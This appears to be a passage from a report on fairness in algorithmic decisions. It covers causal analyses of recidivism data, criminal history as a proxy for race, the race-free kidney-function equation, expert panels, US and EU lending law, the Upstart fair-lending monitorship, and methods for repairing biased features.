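Explaining past injustice can change opinions, though perhaps not by much. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), people who read an explicit account of injustice in bail decisions judged the algorithm less fair. This effect accounted for 2% to 4% of the variation in three fairness ratings. The respondents read only a general description, whereas a sociologist on a panel could explain a particular column and answer questions about it.

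### How one arrow can change the verdict

Disagreement about causes matters because the result of a causal analysis can depend on a single arrow. Suppose that 50% of young defendants and 20% of older ones reoffend, whatever their race, and that 60% of non-white and 40% of white defendants are young. Then 38% of non-white defendants and 32% of white ones reoffend. If the graph has an arrow from race to age, race has an effect of 6 percentage points, all of it through age. If the arrow runs from age to race, the analyst has to compare people of the same age, and the effect is

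Σ [P(reoffends | non-white, age) − P(reoffends | white, age)] · P(age) = 0

where the sum covers both age groups.

In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) found larger changes in the Broward County data on reoffending. They used algorithms that infer a causal graph from data, and specified in advance only that race, sex and age come before prior offences, which come before reoffending. The algorithms could not always determine the direction of the arrows among race, sex and age, so Binkytė and colleagues calculated the results for each possibility.

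They treated age and sex as unacceptable routes for an effect of race, and prior offences as an acceptable one. The table gives the total effect through the unacceptable routes for two algorithms, PC and GES. PC builds a graph by testing which variables are independent of each other, and GES searches for the graph that best fits the data. Positive numbers indicate discrimination against non-white defendants.

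| Assumed arrows | PC | GES |
|---|---|---|
| Race → age, race → sex | 0.096 | 0.084 |
| Race → age, sex → race | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| Age → race, race → sex | −0.064 | 0 |

In the graph produced by the PC algorithm, reversing only the arrow between race and age changes the result from discrimination against non-white defendants to discrimination in their favour. PC's graph also has a direct arrow from race to reoffending, which is missing from the graph produced by GES. This difference matters because Binkytė and colleagues regard a direct effect as always discriminatory.

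An expert could reject both causal arrows between age and race, since neither causes the other. The two may be associated because police arrest members of one group at younger ages and the data include only people who were arrested. A criminologist could raise this possibility, but the five columns contain no information about people who weren't arrested.

Some scholars object to how these graphs represent race. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) discusses Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument that race is not an isolated node in a graph because many complex social features make up the category. For example, if living in segregated housing is part of what it means to be Black in a city, it makes little sense to ask how race affects housing as though the two were separate. In response, the paper distinguishes a change in someone's race from a change in how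 others perceive it. A researcher can study perception by changing the name on a job application, but that experiment can't explain how segregation arose.

### Is criminal history a proxy for race?

Experts can also disagree when they have plenty of data. In *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, Harcourt (2015) opposes risk assessment in sentencing because risk scores have come to depend on criminal history, which he says "has become a proxy for race". He predicts that such scores will worsen racial disparities in prisons. Skeem and Lowenkamp contrast his view with that of Starr, another legal scholar, who accepts the use of criminal history but objects to marital history, employment, education and finances. Former US Attorney General Eric Holder objected to characteristics that people can't change. These three critics would not have agreed on a list of features.

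To test the claim about criminal history, Skeem and Lowenkamp studied 34,794 Black and white federal offenders, matched by age, sex and type of offence. They used a strict definition from Kraemer and colleagues, under which criminal history is a proxy for race only if race alone predicts reoffending as well as race and criminal history together.

By that standard, criminal history is not a proxy for race. Its correlation with later arrest for violence was 0.21, compared with 0.05 for race. About 76% of the effect of race on violent arrest passed through criminal history, so the researchers call it a mediator, a variable that transmits an effect. Criminal history also accounted for 66% of the difference between the groups' average PCRA scores.

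These results undermine the claim that criminal history predicts arrest only because it is a proxy for race. Harcourt's main worry remains, because a mediator can widen a disparity just as a pure proxy can. If race affects criminal history through policing, criminal history is also a candidate for repair under the causal definition. Skeem and Lowenkamp acknowledge that using the PCRA could create disparate impact, which they say people must judge by moral criteria.

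A further dispute concerns arrest as a measure of crime. A commentary from Marquette University Law School argues that rearrest may not reflect actual reoffending, because a criminal record can make someone a "usual suspect" for the police. Skeem and Lowenkamp reject the idea that their findings merely show biased records predicting biased arrests. They reply that criminal history predicts violent arrest similarly well in both groups, that other PCRA scores add to the prediction, and that similar instruments also predict self-reported offences.

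The evidence from self-reports is the most persuasive, though it comes from other instruments. The similar accuracy is less persuasive because past arrests could predict future arrests equally well in each group even if police detect a larger share of one group's offences both before and after the assessment. Lowenkamp worked for the office of the US courts that developed the PCRA, which gave him detailed knowledge of the instrument but also a possible interest in defending it. He advises against using it in sentencing without further research.

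The evidence changed during the debate. A summary of an earlier version, in the American Judges Association's *Risk, Race & Recidivism* (2015), stated that criminal history "fully mediates" the link between race and rearrest. The 2016 revision found only partial mediation. A panel that relied on the first version would have had to reconsider its reasoning.

Field experts can also question how a tool measures criminal history. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite a review of 21 studies in which the average gap between Black and white people on one criminal history scale was only 0.06 standard deviations, although the scale predicted reoffending well. In the sentencing guidelines of four jurisdictions, the average gap was 0.24. In the PCRA, it was 0.34 for criminal history overall and 0.41 for the number of prior arrests. The samples differ, so the measure may not explain all the variation. Still, before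 anyone repairs the existing measure, a panel could ask whether another would predict as well with a smaller gap.

### The kidney-function task force

A US medical panel has already decided how to handle one disputed variable, the use of race in estimating kidney function. Doctors assess kidney function by estimating the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. The usual estimate relies on creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and a widely used equation from 2009 also adjusted for race. According to ACP Internist's *NKF-ASN task force issues final report on use of race* (2021), this adjustment could make the estimate too high for patients who identify as Black, so their kidneys would have appeared healthier than they were.

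The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology appointed a task force to reconsider the adjustment. Healio's *After NKF/ASN task force report, CMS takes on equity issues* (2021) reports that the task force's 14 members began meeting in August 2020 and completed their final report in September 2021. They heard from scientific experts, patients, clinicians and trainees. Clinical Lab Products reports that hundreds of patients and family members contributed.

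The task force recommended a new equation, refitted without race. Dropping the adjustment from the old equation would have given Black patients a formula fitted to everyone else. *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* gives four reasons for the choice: the new equation doesn't include race, its development included diverse people, its possible harms don't fall disproportionately on any one group, and every laboratory could adopt it immediately. The task force also recommended wider use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood, which the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021) describes as a way to confirm the estimate. Kidney specialists were well placed to suggest this better measurement, which a statistician deciding only whether to keep or delete the race column would probably not have thought of.

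It is unclear whether the task force merely endorsed a decision that others had already made. *Reassessing Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (National Kidney Foundation, 2021), the two organisations' August 2021 statement, describes the recommendations as being about "how best to remove race modifiers", which could suggest that removal was already decided. But the task force had submitted its final report by then, so the phrase may describe its conclusion. The statement also credits medical students and junior doctors with leading the call for action, which shows pressure for change but not that the outcome was fixed. Minutes from the task force's first meetings would be better evidence.

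This case differs from most repair decisions because the disputed variable was race itself, not a feature associated with it. Doctors can also check an estimate of kidney function against a more direct measurement, whereas a lender cannot check its predictions for the applicants it rejects.

### Shared blind spots and borrowed authority

Experts who agree may all have overlooked the same thing. *Causal Humility* illustrates the risk with the Adult data, where three causal discovery algorithms gave different results. PC found both direct and indirect paths from sex to income. GES found a direct path to income from sex but none from race. FCI found a fully directed path to income only from marital status and left most other relationships unresolved.

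The Adult data have no columns for discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, so no algorithm could have drawn arrows through these factors. A panel that saw only the GES graph might miss this and conclude that race does not affect income. The paper recommends reporting only that the analysis found no path from race under its assumptions. It also suggests that affected people may notice missing mechanisms that analysts overlook.

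A language model could also suggest proxies or causal arrows that a panel has missed. Zanna and Sano, two of the paper's four authors, have published a method that uses one to guide the search for a causal graph. However, language models are trained on published text, including work by the same kinds of expert, so a model's agreement with the panel is not independent confirmation. The panel would still have to check each suggestion against evidence about the people in the data.

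A company could also use a panel to make a commercial choice look like a scientific finding. *Causal Humility* argues that "causal authority", the weight institutions give to a causal explanation, should not exceed the evidence. The paper asks analysts to disclose important assumptions, let others challenge them, accept "unresolved" as a legitimate finding, and match the strength of any action to the evidence and the possible harm. It adds that an institution may play down uncertainty when it wants a system approved and emphasise it when it wants to delay a remedy.

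The paper proposes a document called a Causal Card to put this into practice. The card records the claim, the graphs considered, the assumptions and omissions, how much the result changes under alternatives, how certain the claim is, and what the institution decides to do. Nobody has yet tested whether these cards improve decisions. The paper gives no general rule for which alternative views are plausible enough to include, so an organiser could exclude an inconvenient one. A written reason for each exclusion would at least let outsiders challenge it.

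### A procedure for consulting a panel

These cases suggest a procedure that a small organisation could follow:

1. Choose members with different knowledge: someone who studies the group difference, someone who works with the records, and people whom the decisions affect. Record their employers and any financial interests.
2. Give everyone the same description of the decision, the features and the differences between groups. Withhold the effect of each choice on accuracy or profit, so that it can't influence their views of what is fair.
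3. Before any discussion, ask each member to write down how each difference arose, what the feature measures in each group, and whether the decision needs it. Then ask separately whether the model may use the difference. Every answer needs a reason and a note of what evidence would change it.
4. Discuss the features on which members disagree, and let them revise their answers. Keep both versions.
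5. Record any remaining dissent in the dissenter's own words.
6. Rerun the analysis under each view that still has a defender.

Writing first keeps a senior member from setting everyone else's opinion. Separating factual questions from moral ones shows whether more evidence could help.

The organiser should not average the answers. If half the panel wants to leave a feature alone and the other half wants to repair it fully, the average is a partial repair that nobody recommended. Partial repair could even make the groups easier to tell apart, as in the earlier examples.

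The final step shows how much a disagreement matters. Suppose men's incomes average 50 and women's 40, in thousands, with bell-shaped distributions and a standard deviation of 10 in each group. A lender approves everyone above 45. The panel agrees that differences in education account for 4 of the 10 units, but its members hold three views about what is acceptable. The analyst raises women's incomes accordingly and leaves men's unchanged:

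| View | Women's average income after repair | Women approved | Men approved | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole difference is acceptable | 40 | 31% | 69% | 0.45 |
| Only the part due to education is acceptable | 46 | 54% | 69% | 0.78 |
| None of it is acceptable | 50 | 69% | 69% | 1 |

Here the disagreement about education changes the ratio from 0.78 to 1, so the lender can't treat it as a technical detail.

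Software can explore more graphs than a panel could draw. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly resamples the data, finds the graphs compatible with experts' restrictions, and reports how the fairness results vary. An expert might, for example, rule out an arrow from income to age without having to specify the others. The method assumes that no unrecorded variable affects the recorded ones, so panel members still need to ask which variables are missing. It also can't be used to choose among the three views in the income example, because people who hold different views may agree on every arrow.

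For that example, a Causal Card would classify any claim that the lender's approvals are fair as "assumption-sensitive", meaning the claim depends on which view one accepts. *Causal Humility* separates this finding from the institution's decision. Whoever is responsible for the model must choose a view and give a reason, and the dissenting answers stay on file for anyone who later reviews the choice.

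## Legal limits and how lenders review variables

A panel can recommend a repair that a lender can't legally carry out. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means deciding by a protected attribute or a stand-in for it, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that harms one group more without sufficient justification. In lending, the main federal statutes are the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which covers all kinds of credit.

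*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), a report on an AI lender by the law firm Relman Colfax, explains how practitioners have applied the two ideas. A variable raises a risk of disparate treatment if it is a "close proxy", often understood as one whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected attribute. This is a looser form of the predictiveness definition, and Colorado's draft coefficient-shift test follows the same reasoning.

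Disparate impact involves three questions. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group? If so, does it serve a legitimate business need? And could a less discriminatory model serve that need as well? Using a close proxy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to fail this test.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Regulation B sets out the detailed rules under ECOA. Since the 1970s, it had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit decisions. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, replaced that statement with one saying that ECOA does not provide for the test. The change took effect on 21 July.

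Under the new official commentary, a neutral criterion is still unlawful if it functions as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected attribute. This is narrower than the usual idea of a close proxy because it requires intention. If a lender's model used part-time work only as a stand-in for sex, a challenger would also have to show that the lender meant to favour or disfavour one sex. The wording does not settle whether a lender shows that intention by keeping a variable after testing it and learning how it works. The CFPB left the courts to decide what evidence is sufficient.

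The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of ECOA. The Fair Housing Act forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court read those words as referring to effects. ECOA has no similar phrase. Opponents reply that congressional committee reports endorsed the effects test in 1976. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA. *The Fair Lending Model* states that courts have consistently found that ECOA covers disparate impact. The CFPB, however, counts only two appeals courts that have held this, both without analysing the text, and two more that assumed it without deciding.

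Two lawsuits challenge the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in May 2026 but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule. Written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the second, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed on 29 October.

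Many lenders will still have to consider disparate impact whatever the courts decide about ECOA. The Fair Housing Act continues to apply to mortgages, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules of their own. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using inferred group labels to check their decisions. The CFPB declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

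### Using group data to fit a repair

Repair is meant to reduce disparate impact, but it may be disparate treatment, because the repaired value depends on a person's group. A lender that repaired real applications would treat two people with the same income differently because of their sex or race.

Regulation B appears to rule this out. Its commentary lets certain credit scoring systems use age, as long as being elderly never counts against an applicant, but bars them from using any other protected attribute as a variable. Lenders also cannot evaluate applications with information they are allowed to collect only to test themselves for discrimination.

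A lender could instead repair only the training data, so that the finished model never takes an applicant's group as an input. The legal position of this approach is less clear, but the repair may achieve little. In the first income example, if a model learned a cut-off of 35 from the repaired incomes and the lender applied it to unrepaired applications, the disparate impact ratio would still be 0.5.

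Most lenders avoid even this use of group data. One bank lawyer told the interviewers for *The Fair Lending Model* that people in the industry don't think they can consider demographics when building a model, even to reduce discrimination. The paper disagrees, citing work by the legal scholar Pauline Kim, but doesn't argue the point in detail. The CFPB is closer to the lawyer's view, and worries that the threat of disparate impact claims pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, a practice it considers constitutionally doubtful. Its new wording on proxies also covers criteria intended to *advantage* a group, so a repair designed to help a group could be challenged.

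Some firms train many models without group data, then use that data to measure the gap between groups in each model's decisions and choose among the models. One engineer said their firm's legal and compliance staff were happy with this approach. Another said their firm had gone further, using a second neural network to reduce bias during training, and had found this far more effective than removing features.

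### California's employment rules and the EU AI Act

California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, use a different definition. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with" a protected one. This is the association definition, and it doesn't depend on intention or on why the feature predicts anything. Using a proxy is unlawful only if it discriminates, subject to the usual defences. Evidence that the employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant to a claim. An employer in California may therefore need to examine a feature that a lender could approve because it isn't a close proxy.

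The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The Act lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to this data, not pass it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

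The permission covers correction as well as detection, so it suits repair better than US lending law does. The duty to delete the data makes it hard to use any method that needs each new applicant's group. Sex and age are not on the EU's list of sensitive data, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the permission and the timetable for high-risk systems, so developers should check the version in force.

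### How US lenders review variables

*The Fair Lending Model* uses 35 interviews to show what lenders do in practice. By main role, the participants were 11 engineers, 10 people from outside firms such as vendors, seven lawyers and seven regulators. They spoke before the CFPB finalised its rule, and none came from a small lender or a state regulator. Some may have described their employers' work too favourably.

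Lenders usually begin by rating the risk of the whole model. They scrutinize models used to set prices or approve loans more closely than those with little direct effect on customers. Reviewers then go through the variables twice. In the first, qualitative review, they look for protected attributes and obvious proxies for them, and ask whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. In the second, quantitative review, they look for variables that correlate strongly with a protected attribute.

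A former regulator said that many institutions record the results in three lists:

| List | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | Clear and defensible relationship to credit |
| Yellow | Needs further analysis |
| Red | Not allowed in models |

The lists are quick to use, but they combine different ideas of a proxy. The correlation check measures association, so it would flag the length of someone's credit history even though that may not be a close proxy for age. Putting a variable on the green list also doesn't settle whether the difference between groups is fair. Reviewers judge variables one at a time, so complex proxies can pass.

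The riskiest models then undergo a disparate impact review, in which many firms calculate the disparate impact ratio. One lawyer's institution instead compared the model's predictions with each group's past default rates. If the model didn't widen the historical gap between groups, the institution considered the risk low. Under this method, a model can be considered low risk even if it reproduces the whole gap, including any part that the lender's earlier pricing or decisions caused.

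Some firms do much less. One lawyer said that their bank often saw no value in testing a model built from ordinary credit data, partly because the bank wasn't sure what it would change in response to the results. An engineer said that tests of credit models mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects several other attributes. Another lawyer pointed out that testing when the law doesn't require it can create legal risk, presumably because the results could become evidence against the firm.

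### Keeping group data from modellers

Many lenders have one team build the model without seeing anyone's race or sex, while a second team holds that data and tests the finished model. This split is meant to prevent modellers from using protected attributes, but at some firms it also keeps them from seeing the test results. One engineer described modellers who were told to change their model but not what was wrong with it.

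A lawyer described a compromise at one institution, where modellers can submit a model to an automatic tool that estimates its bias without showing them the underlying data. The institution limits the number of submissions, because someone who tried 150 versions could start to work out the demographic information from the results.

This division makes repair awkward because only the second team could carry it out, and passing the repaired values to the modellers could reveal people's groups. The same risk would arise if a trusted third party did the repair.

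### Dropping one feature at a time

When a review finds a disparity, the usual remedy is "drop-one" analysis. The lender removes one feature, retrains the model, and measures how far the disparity and the accuracy change. It then puts the feature back and tries the next. These invented results show how the choice depends on the loss of accuracy that the lender will accept:

| Feature removed | AUC for repayment | Disparate impact ratio |
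|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.75 |
| Type of telephone | 0.799 | 0.76 |
| Time at current address | 0.794 | 0.82 |
| Postcode | 0.786 | 0.89 |

A lender that accepts no loss in AUC will keep the original model. One that accepts a 1% fall can go down to 0.792 and will remove time at current address. One that accepts a 2% fall will remove postcode.

Lenders have no agreed limit on how much performance they will lose to make a model fairer. A former regulator knew of several companies that tolerated no change at all, while some firms that compare thousands of candidate models accept a loss of 1% or 2%. Lenders also measure the loss differently, using AUC, the KS statistic, accuracy or a forecast in dollars. One consultant complained of a double standard, because a lender may let a model's performance deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet reject a fairer model that performs slightly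 worse.

Several participants thought drop-one analysis inadequate for complex models. Such models can make up for a missing feature with others that correlate with it.

### Who takes part in the reviews

Compliance staff, lawyers, engineers and outside vendors do most of this work, and regulators' examiners inspect it. Business executives usually make the final decision. One engineer explained that an executive may reject a fairer model as too costly, as long as the business accepts the legal risk. Several participants said they worried more about examinations than about lawsuits.

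The paper doesn't identify any participant as a sociologist or a representative of borrowers, but lenders may consult such people. The researchers chose whom to interview, sorted them into four broad roles and withheld identifying details, so a social scientist at a consultancy would appear only as a "third party". Still, the reviews participants described focus on whether a variable relates to credit and how strongly it correlates with a group. No participant described asking why the groups differ, which is the main question outside experts could help answer.

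### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, the lending platform where Sharma works, is a rare case in which outsiders tested a working model and published their findings. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders' use of educational data could penalise graduates of historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, that Relman Colfax would test its model as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax worked with two other firms, Sentrana and BLDS, and published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. BLDS has since become a plaintiff in the first lawsuit against the CFPB's rule.

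Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and began grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for what it called minority-serving institutions, where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group, so that each college is compared with the average for its own type. If graduates of minority-serving institutions earn $40,000 on average and other graduates earn $50,000, a minority-serving institution whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its average. The model therefore treats it like a college that isn't minority-serving and whose graduates earn $55,000.

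This repairs one feature, though Upstart doesn't call it a repair. It equalises the averages of the two types of college but not their whole distributions. It also avoids using an applicant's own race, because everyone who attended the same college gets the same value. For the same reason, it doesn't help Black graduates of other colleges.

The monitor then confirmed that none of the variables was itself a protected attribute and used quantitative tests to look for close proxies. Many lenders also judge variables by whether they look suspicious, but the monitor did not. It found no variable that was highly likely to be a proxy for race, national origin or sex.

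Some variables could very likely predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor found no evidence that this was the only or main reason they helped to predict repayment, so they were proxies by association but not close proxies. Upstart nevertheless had a policy of truncating certain time-related variables, and extended it on the monitor's advice. If a lender capped the length of credit history at 25 years, for example, people with histories of 30 and 45 years would have the same recorded value. The lender wouldn't need to know anyone's age, because the same cap would apply to everyone.

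The monitor also compared approval rates. Black applicants were less likely to be approved, and the disparity was statistically and practically significant. The monitor counted a disparate impact ratio below 0.90 as practically significant, which is stricter than the usual 0.8. Interest rates also differed for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but the differences were too small to meet its standard.

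### Why a model without close proxies can have unequal results

A model can produce this combination if it uses a feature that predicts repayment equally well in every group but is distributed differently between them. Suppose 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants have low debts. In both groups, 5% of borrowers with low debts and 20% of those with high debts default. Adding race to a regression wouldn't change the coefficient on debt, so debt is not a close proxy. But a lender that approves only people with low debts has a disparate impact ratio of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

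Small differences can also add up across features. Suppose a model adds together five unrelated, bell-shaped features, each averaging 0.2 standard deviations lower for Black applicants than for white applicants, and approves half of white applicants. If it used only one feature, it would approve 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84. With all five, the gap in the total is 0.2 × √5 = 0.45 standard deviations, so it approves only 33%, a ratio of 0.65. Each feature alone would predict an applicant's race with an AUC of just 0.56.

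The model may also contain proxies that the tests missed. The monitor tested the model's input variables, but a complex model can combine them internally, and the monitor didn't test whether those combinations predict race. It acknowledges that it therefore can't rule proxies out. A partial proxy could also fall short of the monitor's standard for a proxy and still widen the gap. The published findings don't show how much of Upstart's disparity each explanation accounts for.

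### The dispute over a fairer model

After finding a disparity, the monitor searched for an alternative model and found one that would probably have been viable and reduced the gap for Black applicants. Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor recommended a method for choosing future models instead of the alternative it had found. Upstart accepted most of the method but not the rule for deciding when an alternative performs well enough.

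The monitor estimated a likely range for the existing model's performance and would accept any alternative whose estimated performance fell inside it. Upstart preferred to estimate the difference between the two models directly. Suppose the existing model scores 0.800, with a likely range of 0.790 to 0.810, and the alternative scores 0.795. The monitor would accept the alternative. Upstart might estimate the difference as 0.005, give or take 0.001, and reject the alternative as definitely worse. Its estimate can be this precise because both models make predictions for the same borrowers, so their chance errors largely cancel out in the difference, as they do in the coefficient-shift test.

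Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether the alternative is worse at all. The monitor objects that a real difference may be too small to matter in practice, but the monitor's range is an imperfect guide to which differences matter. If the range reflects sampling error, testing on more borrowers will narrow it, even though a given loss of accuracy will cost the lender just as much. A limit on the extra cost of defaults, set before anyone sees the candidate models, would address the question more directly.

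The monitor's estimates of the loss in performance were mixed. The alternative it had found predicted default with nearly the same accuracy as the existing model, but Upstart's model also predicts early repayment, which affects investors' returns. Upstart argued that its business depends on giving investors the most accurate predictions possible. The monitor warned that if an alternative must perform exactly as well as the existing model, lenders may rarely if ever adopt one, because they have already optimised the existing model for the measure they use to compare the two.

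The two sides never resolved the dispute, and the monitor conceded that a court might agree with Upstart. Under the CFPB's current interpretation, ECOA does not require a lender to look for a less discriminatory model.

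## Choosing to leave, remove or repair each feature

Once the tests are finished and the panel has given its views, someone has to decide what to do with each feature. Sharma notes that lenders usually either keep or remove a flagged feature, but there are options in between.

### The options

The six incomes from the first example show how the options differ. The lender approves everyone with a recorded income of 35 or more.

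| Treatment | Recorded incomes, S = 0 | Recorded incomes, S = 1 | People whose income reveals their group | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 20, 30, 40 | 30, 40, 50 | 2 of 6 | 0.5 |
| Cap at 40, with a minimum of 30 | 30, 30, 40 | 30, 40, 40 | None | 0.5 |
| Repair halfway | 22.5, 32.5, 42.5 | 27.5, 37.5, 47.5 | 6 of 6 | 0.5 |
| Repair fully | 25, 35, 45 | 25, 35, 45 | None | 1 |
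| Remove | None | None | None | 1 |

If the lender removes income and knows nothing else, it has to treat everyone alike, so the ratio is 1 but the decisions are useless.

Capping or coarsening records several values as one, which stops unusual values from singling people out. But it doesn't change the approval gap in this example, so it suits a lender worried about disparate treatment better than one trying to raise the disparate impact ratio. Coarsening can also leave a feature strongly associated with a protected attribute. Merging "husband" and "wife" in the Adult data, for example, would create a category in which 89% of the people are men.

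Partial repair is useful if only part of a group difference is objectionable. Rank-based repair needs values with a natural order, so it doesn't work for postcodes. A lender could instead replace the postcode with whatever the postcode is meant to measure, such as the local unemployment rate, and judge that feature separately.

Repairing a feature normally requires knowing each person's group. Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, propose applying a single rule to everyone instead. Their method needs only the feature's distribution within each group of a wider population, which could come from a census. It assumes that the data are an unbiased sample of that population, which loan applicants may not be.

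A single rule can also destroy useful information. In the six incomes, the groups differ only because one includes a person who earns 20 and the other a person who earns 50. A rule that ignores group can give both groups the same distribution only if it records the same income for these two people or draws their recorded incomes at random with the same probabilities. The lender could then no longer distinguish the highest earner from the lowest.

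### A decision table

Developers can combine the test results, the feature's usefulness and the panel's judgement as follows, starting at the top and stopping at the first row that fits:

| Does it reveal the group? | Does it predict Y within groups? | Expert judgement | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any result | No, alone or with other features | Not needed | Remove |
| Very little, alone or with other features | Yes | Not needed | Leave |
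| Mainly through a few values | Yes | The rest of the feature is acceptable | Coarsen or cap |
| Yes | Yes | The whole difference is acceptable | Leave and record the reason |
| Yes | Yes | Part of the difference is acceptable | Repair partly |
| Yes | Yes | The difference is unacceptable, or the record is distorted | Repair fully or find a better measure |

If the panel can't agree, whoever is responsible for the model has to choose a view before using the last four rows. The table covers features one at a time, so its answers are provisional until the developers have tested the whole set together.

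Suppose a lender applies the table to five features and gets these invented results:

| Feature | Protected attribute | AUC for the group | Predicts repayment within groups? | Panel's finding | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time work | Sex | 0.65 | No | Not needed | Remove |
| Length of credit history | Age | 0.85 | Yes | Experience matters, but very long histories mostly reveal age | Cap at 25 years |
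| Debt payments as a share of income | Race | 0.56 | Yes | The figures are accurate and borrowers must make the payments | Leave |
| Income | Sex | 0.76 | Yes | Education explains 4 of the 10 units between men and women, and only that part is acceptable | Raise women's incomes by 6 |
| Limit on an existing credit card | Sex | 0.62 | Yes | The bank used to give women lower limits than men with the same record | Repair fully |

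Removing part-time work as a feature may still reduce accuracy if women and men repay at different rates. Leaving debt payments alone can preserve an approval gap, as in the earlier example of low and high debts.

The case for full repair is clearest for the card limit, because that column records the bank's own past treatment of women. For income, the panel's finding matches the middle of the three views in the earlier example, the one that gave a ratio of 0.78. A lender that can't legally use group data for repair would have to leave, cap or remove these two features, or look for better measures.

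### How much accuracy repair costs

Feldman and colleagues repaired all the ordered columns in the Adult and German Credit data by varying amounts and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. They measured utility as 1 minus the balanced error rate for predicting Y, so guessing scores 50%. On the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, full repair reduced utility only slightly, from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, utility fell from about 72% to 50%, so the classifier was no better than guessing. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the outcomes recorded in each data set. A developer would have to try a repair to find out which result to expect.

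del Barrio and colleagues tested what happens if a firm can't retrain its model. They trained logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on five numeric columns of the unrepaired Adult data. They then repaired only the 2,500 test records.

| Repair of the test records | Error, logistic regression | Ratio, logistic regression | Error, random forest | Ratio, random forest |
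|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Random partial repair | 20.7% (λ = 0.3) | See below | 19.3% (λ = 0.5) | See below |
| Moving values part of the way | 21.4% (λ = 0.55) | See below | 20.8% (λ = 0.5) | See below |
| Full repair, one feature at a time | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Full repair, all five together | 20.8% | 1 | 20.5% | 1 |

For partial repair, these are the values of λ at which the confidence interval for the ratio reached 0.8. If only the upper end of the interval reached 0.8, the estimated ratios were still below it.

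Repair barely reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, but that model was initially little better than classing everyone as a low earner. This rule has an error of about 24%, because about 24% of people in the full Adult data earn more than $50,000. The random forest was initially about 7 percentage points better than the rule, and full repair of all five features removed roughly half of that advantage.

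Moving values part of the way gave higher errors than fully repairing all the features together, so partial repair does not always keep errors lower. But the full repair is hard to use in practice when the groups differ in size, because it matches one person with several people in the other group and splits that person's record into several weighted copies. A lender has to make one decision per applicant. If it chose a copy at random, two applicants from the same group with identical records could get different decisions.

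del Barrio and colleagues also tried averaging the copies, so that each person had one repaired record. The errors after full repair then rose to 21.8% for logistic regression and 22.7% for the random forest, and the ratios were 0.94 and 1.10.

### Repairing only the amount of credit

Repairing a single column might preserve more accuracy than repairing them all. De-Diego and colleagues tried this on German Credit, repairing only the amount of credit, with age as the protected attribute. They compared three ways of extending the repair to amounts missing from the training data: assigning each new amount one of the existing repaired values, using a smooth curve, or using the curve only for larger amounts, where data are sparse. These are averages over ten splits of the data:

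| Model | Ratio, original | Ratio, existing values | Ratio, smooth curve | Ratio, mixed | Accuracy, original | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.793 | 0.775 | 72.1% | 72.4–72.9% |
| Decision tree | 0.890 | 0.893 | 0.788 | 0.880 | 71.6% | 72.2–72.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.778 | 0.806 | 0.932 | 0.839 | 75.7% | 73.7–74.7% |

The ratio rose for at least one model under every option, and accuracy never changed by more than two percentage points. Gradient boosting with the smooth curve improved most. But the same curve lowered the decision tree's ratio from 0.890 to 0.788, so repairing this column doesn't guarantee an improvement when the model is unknown.

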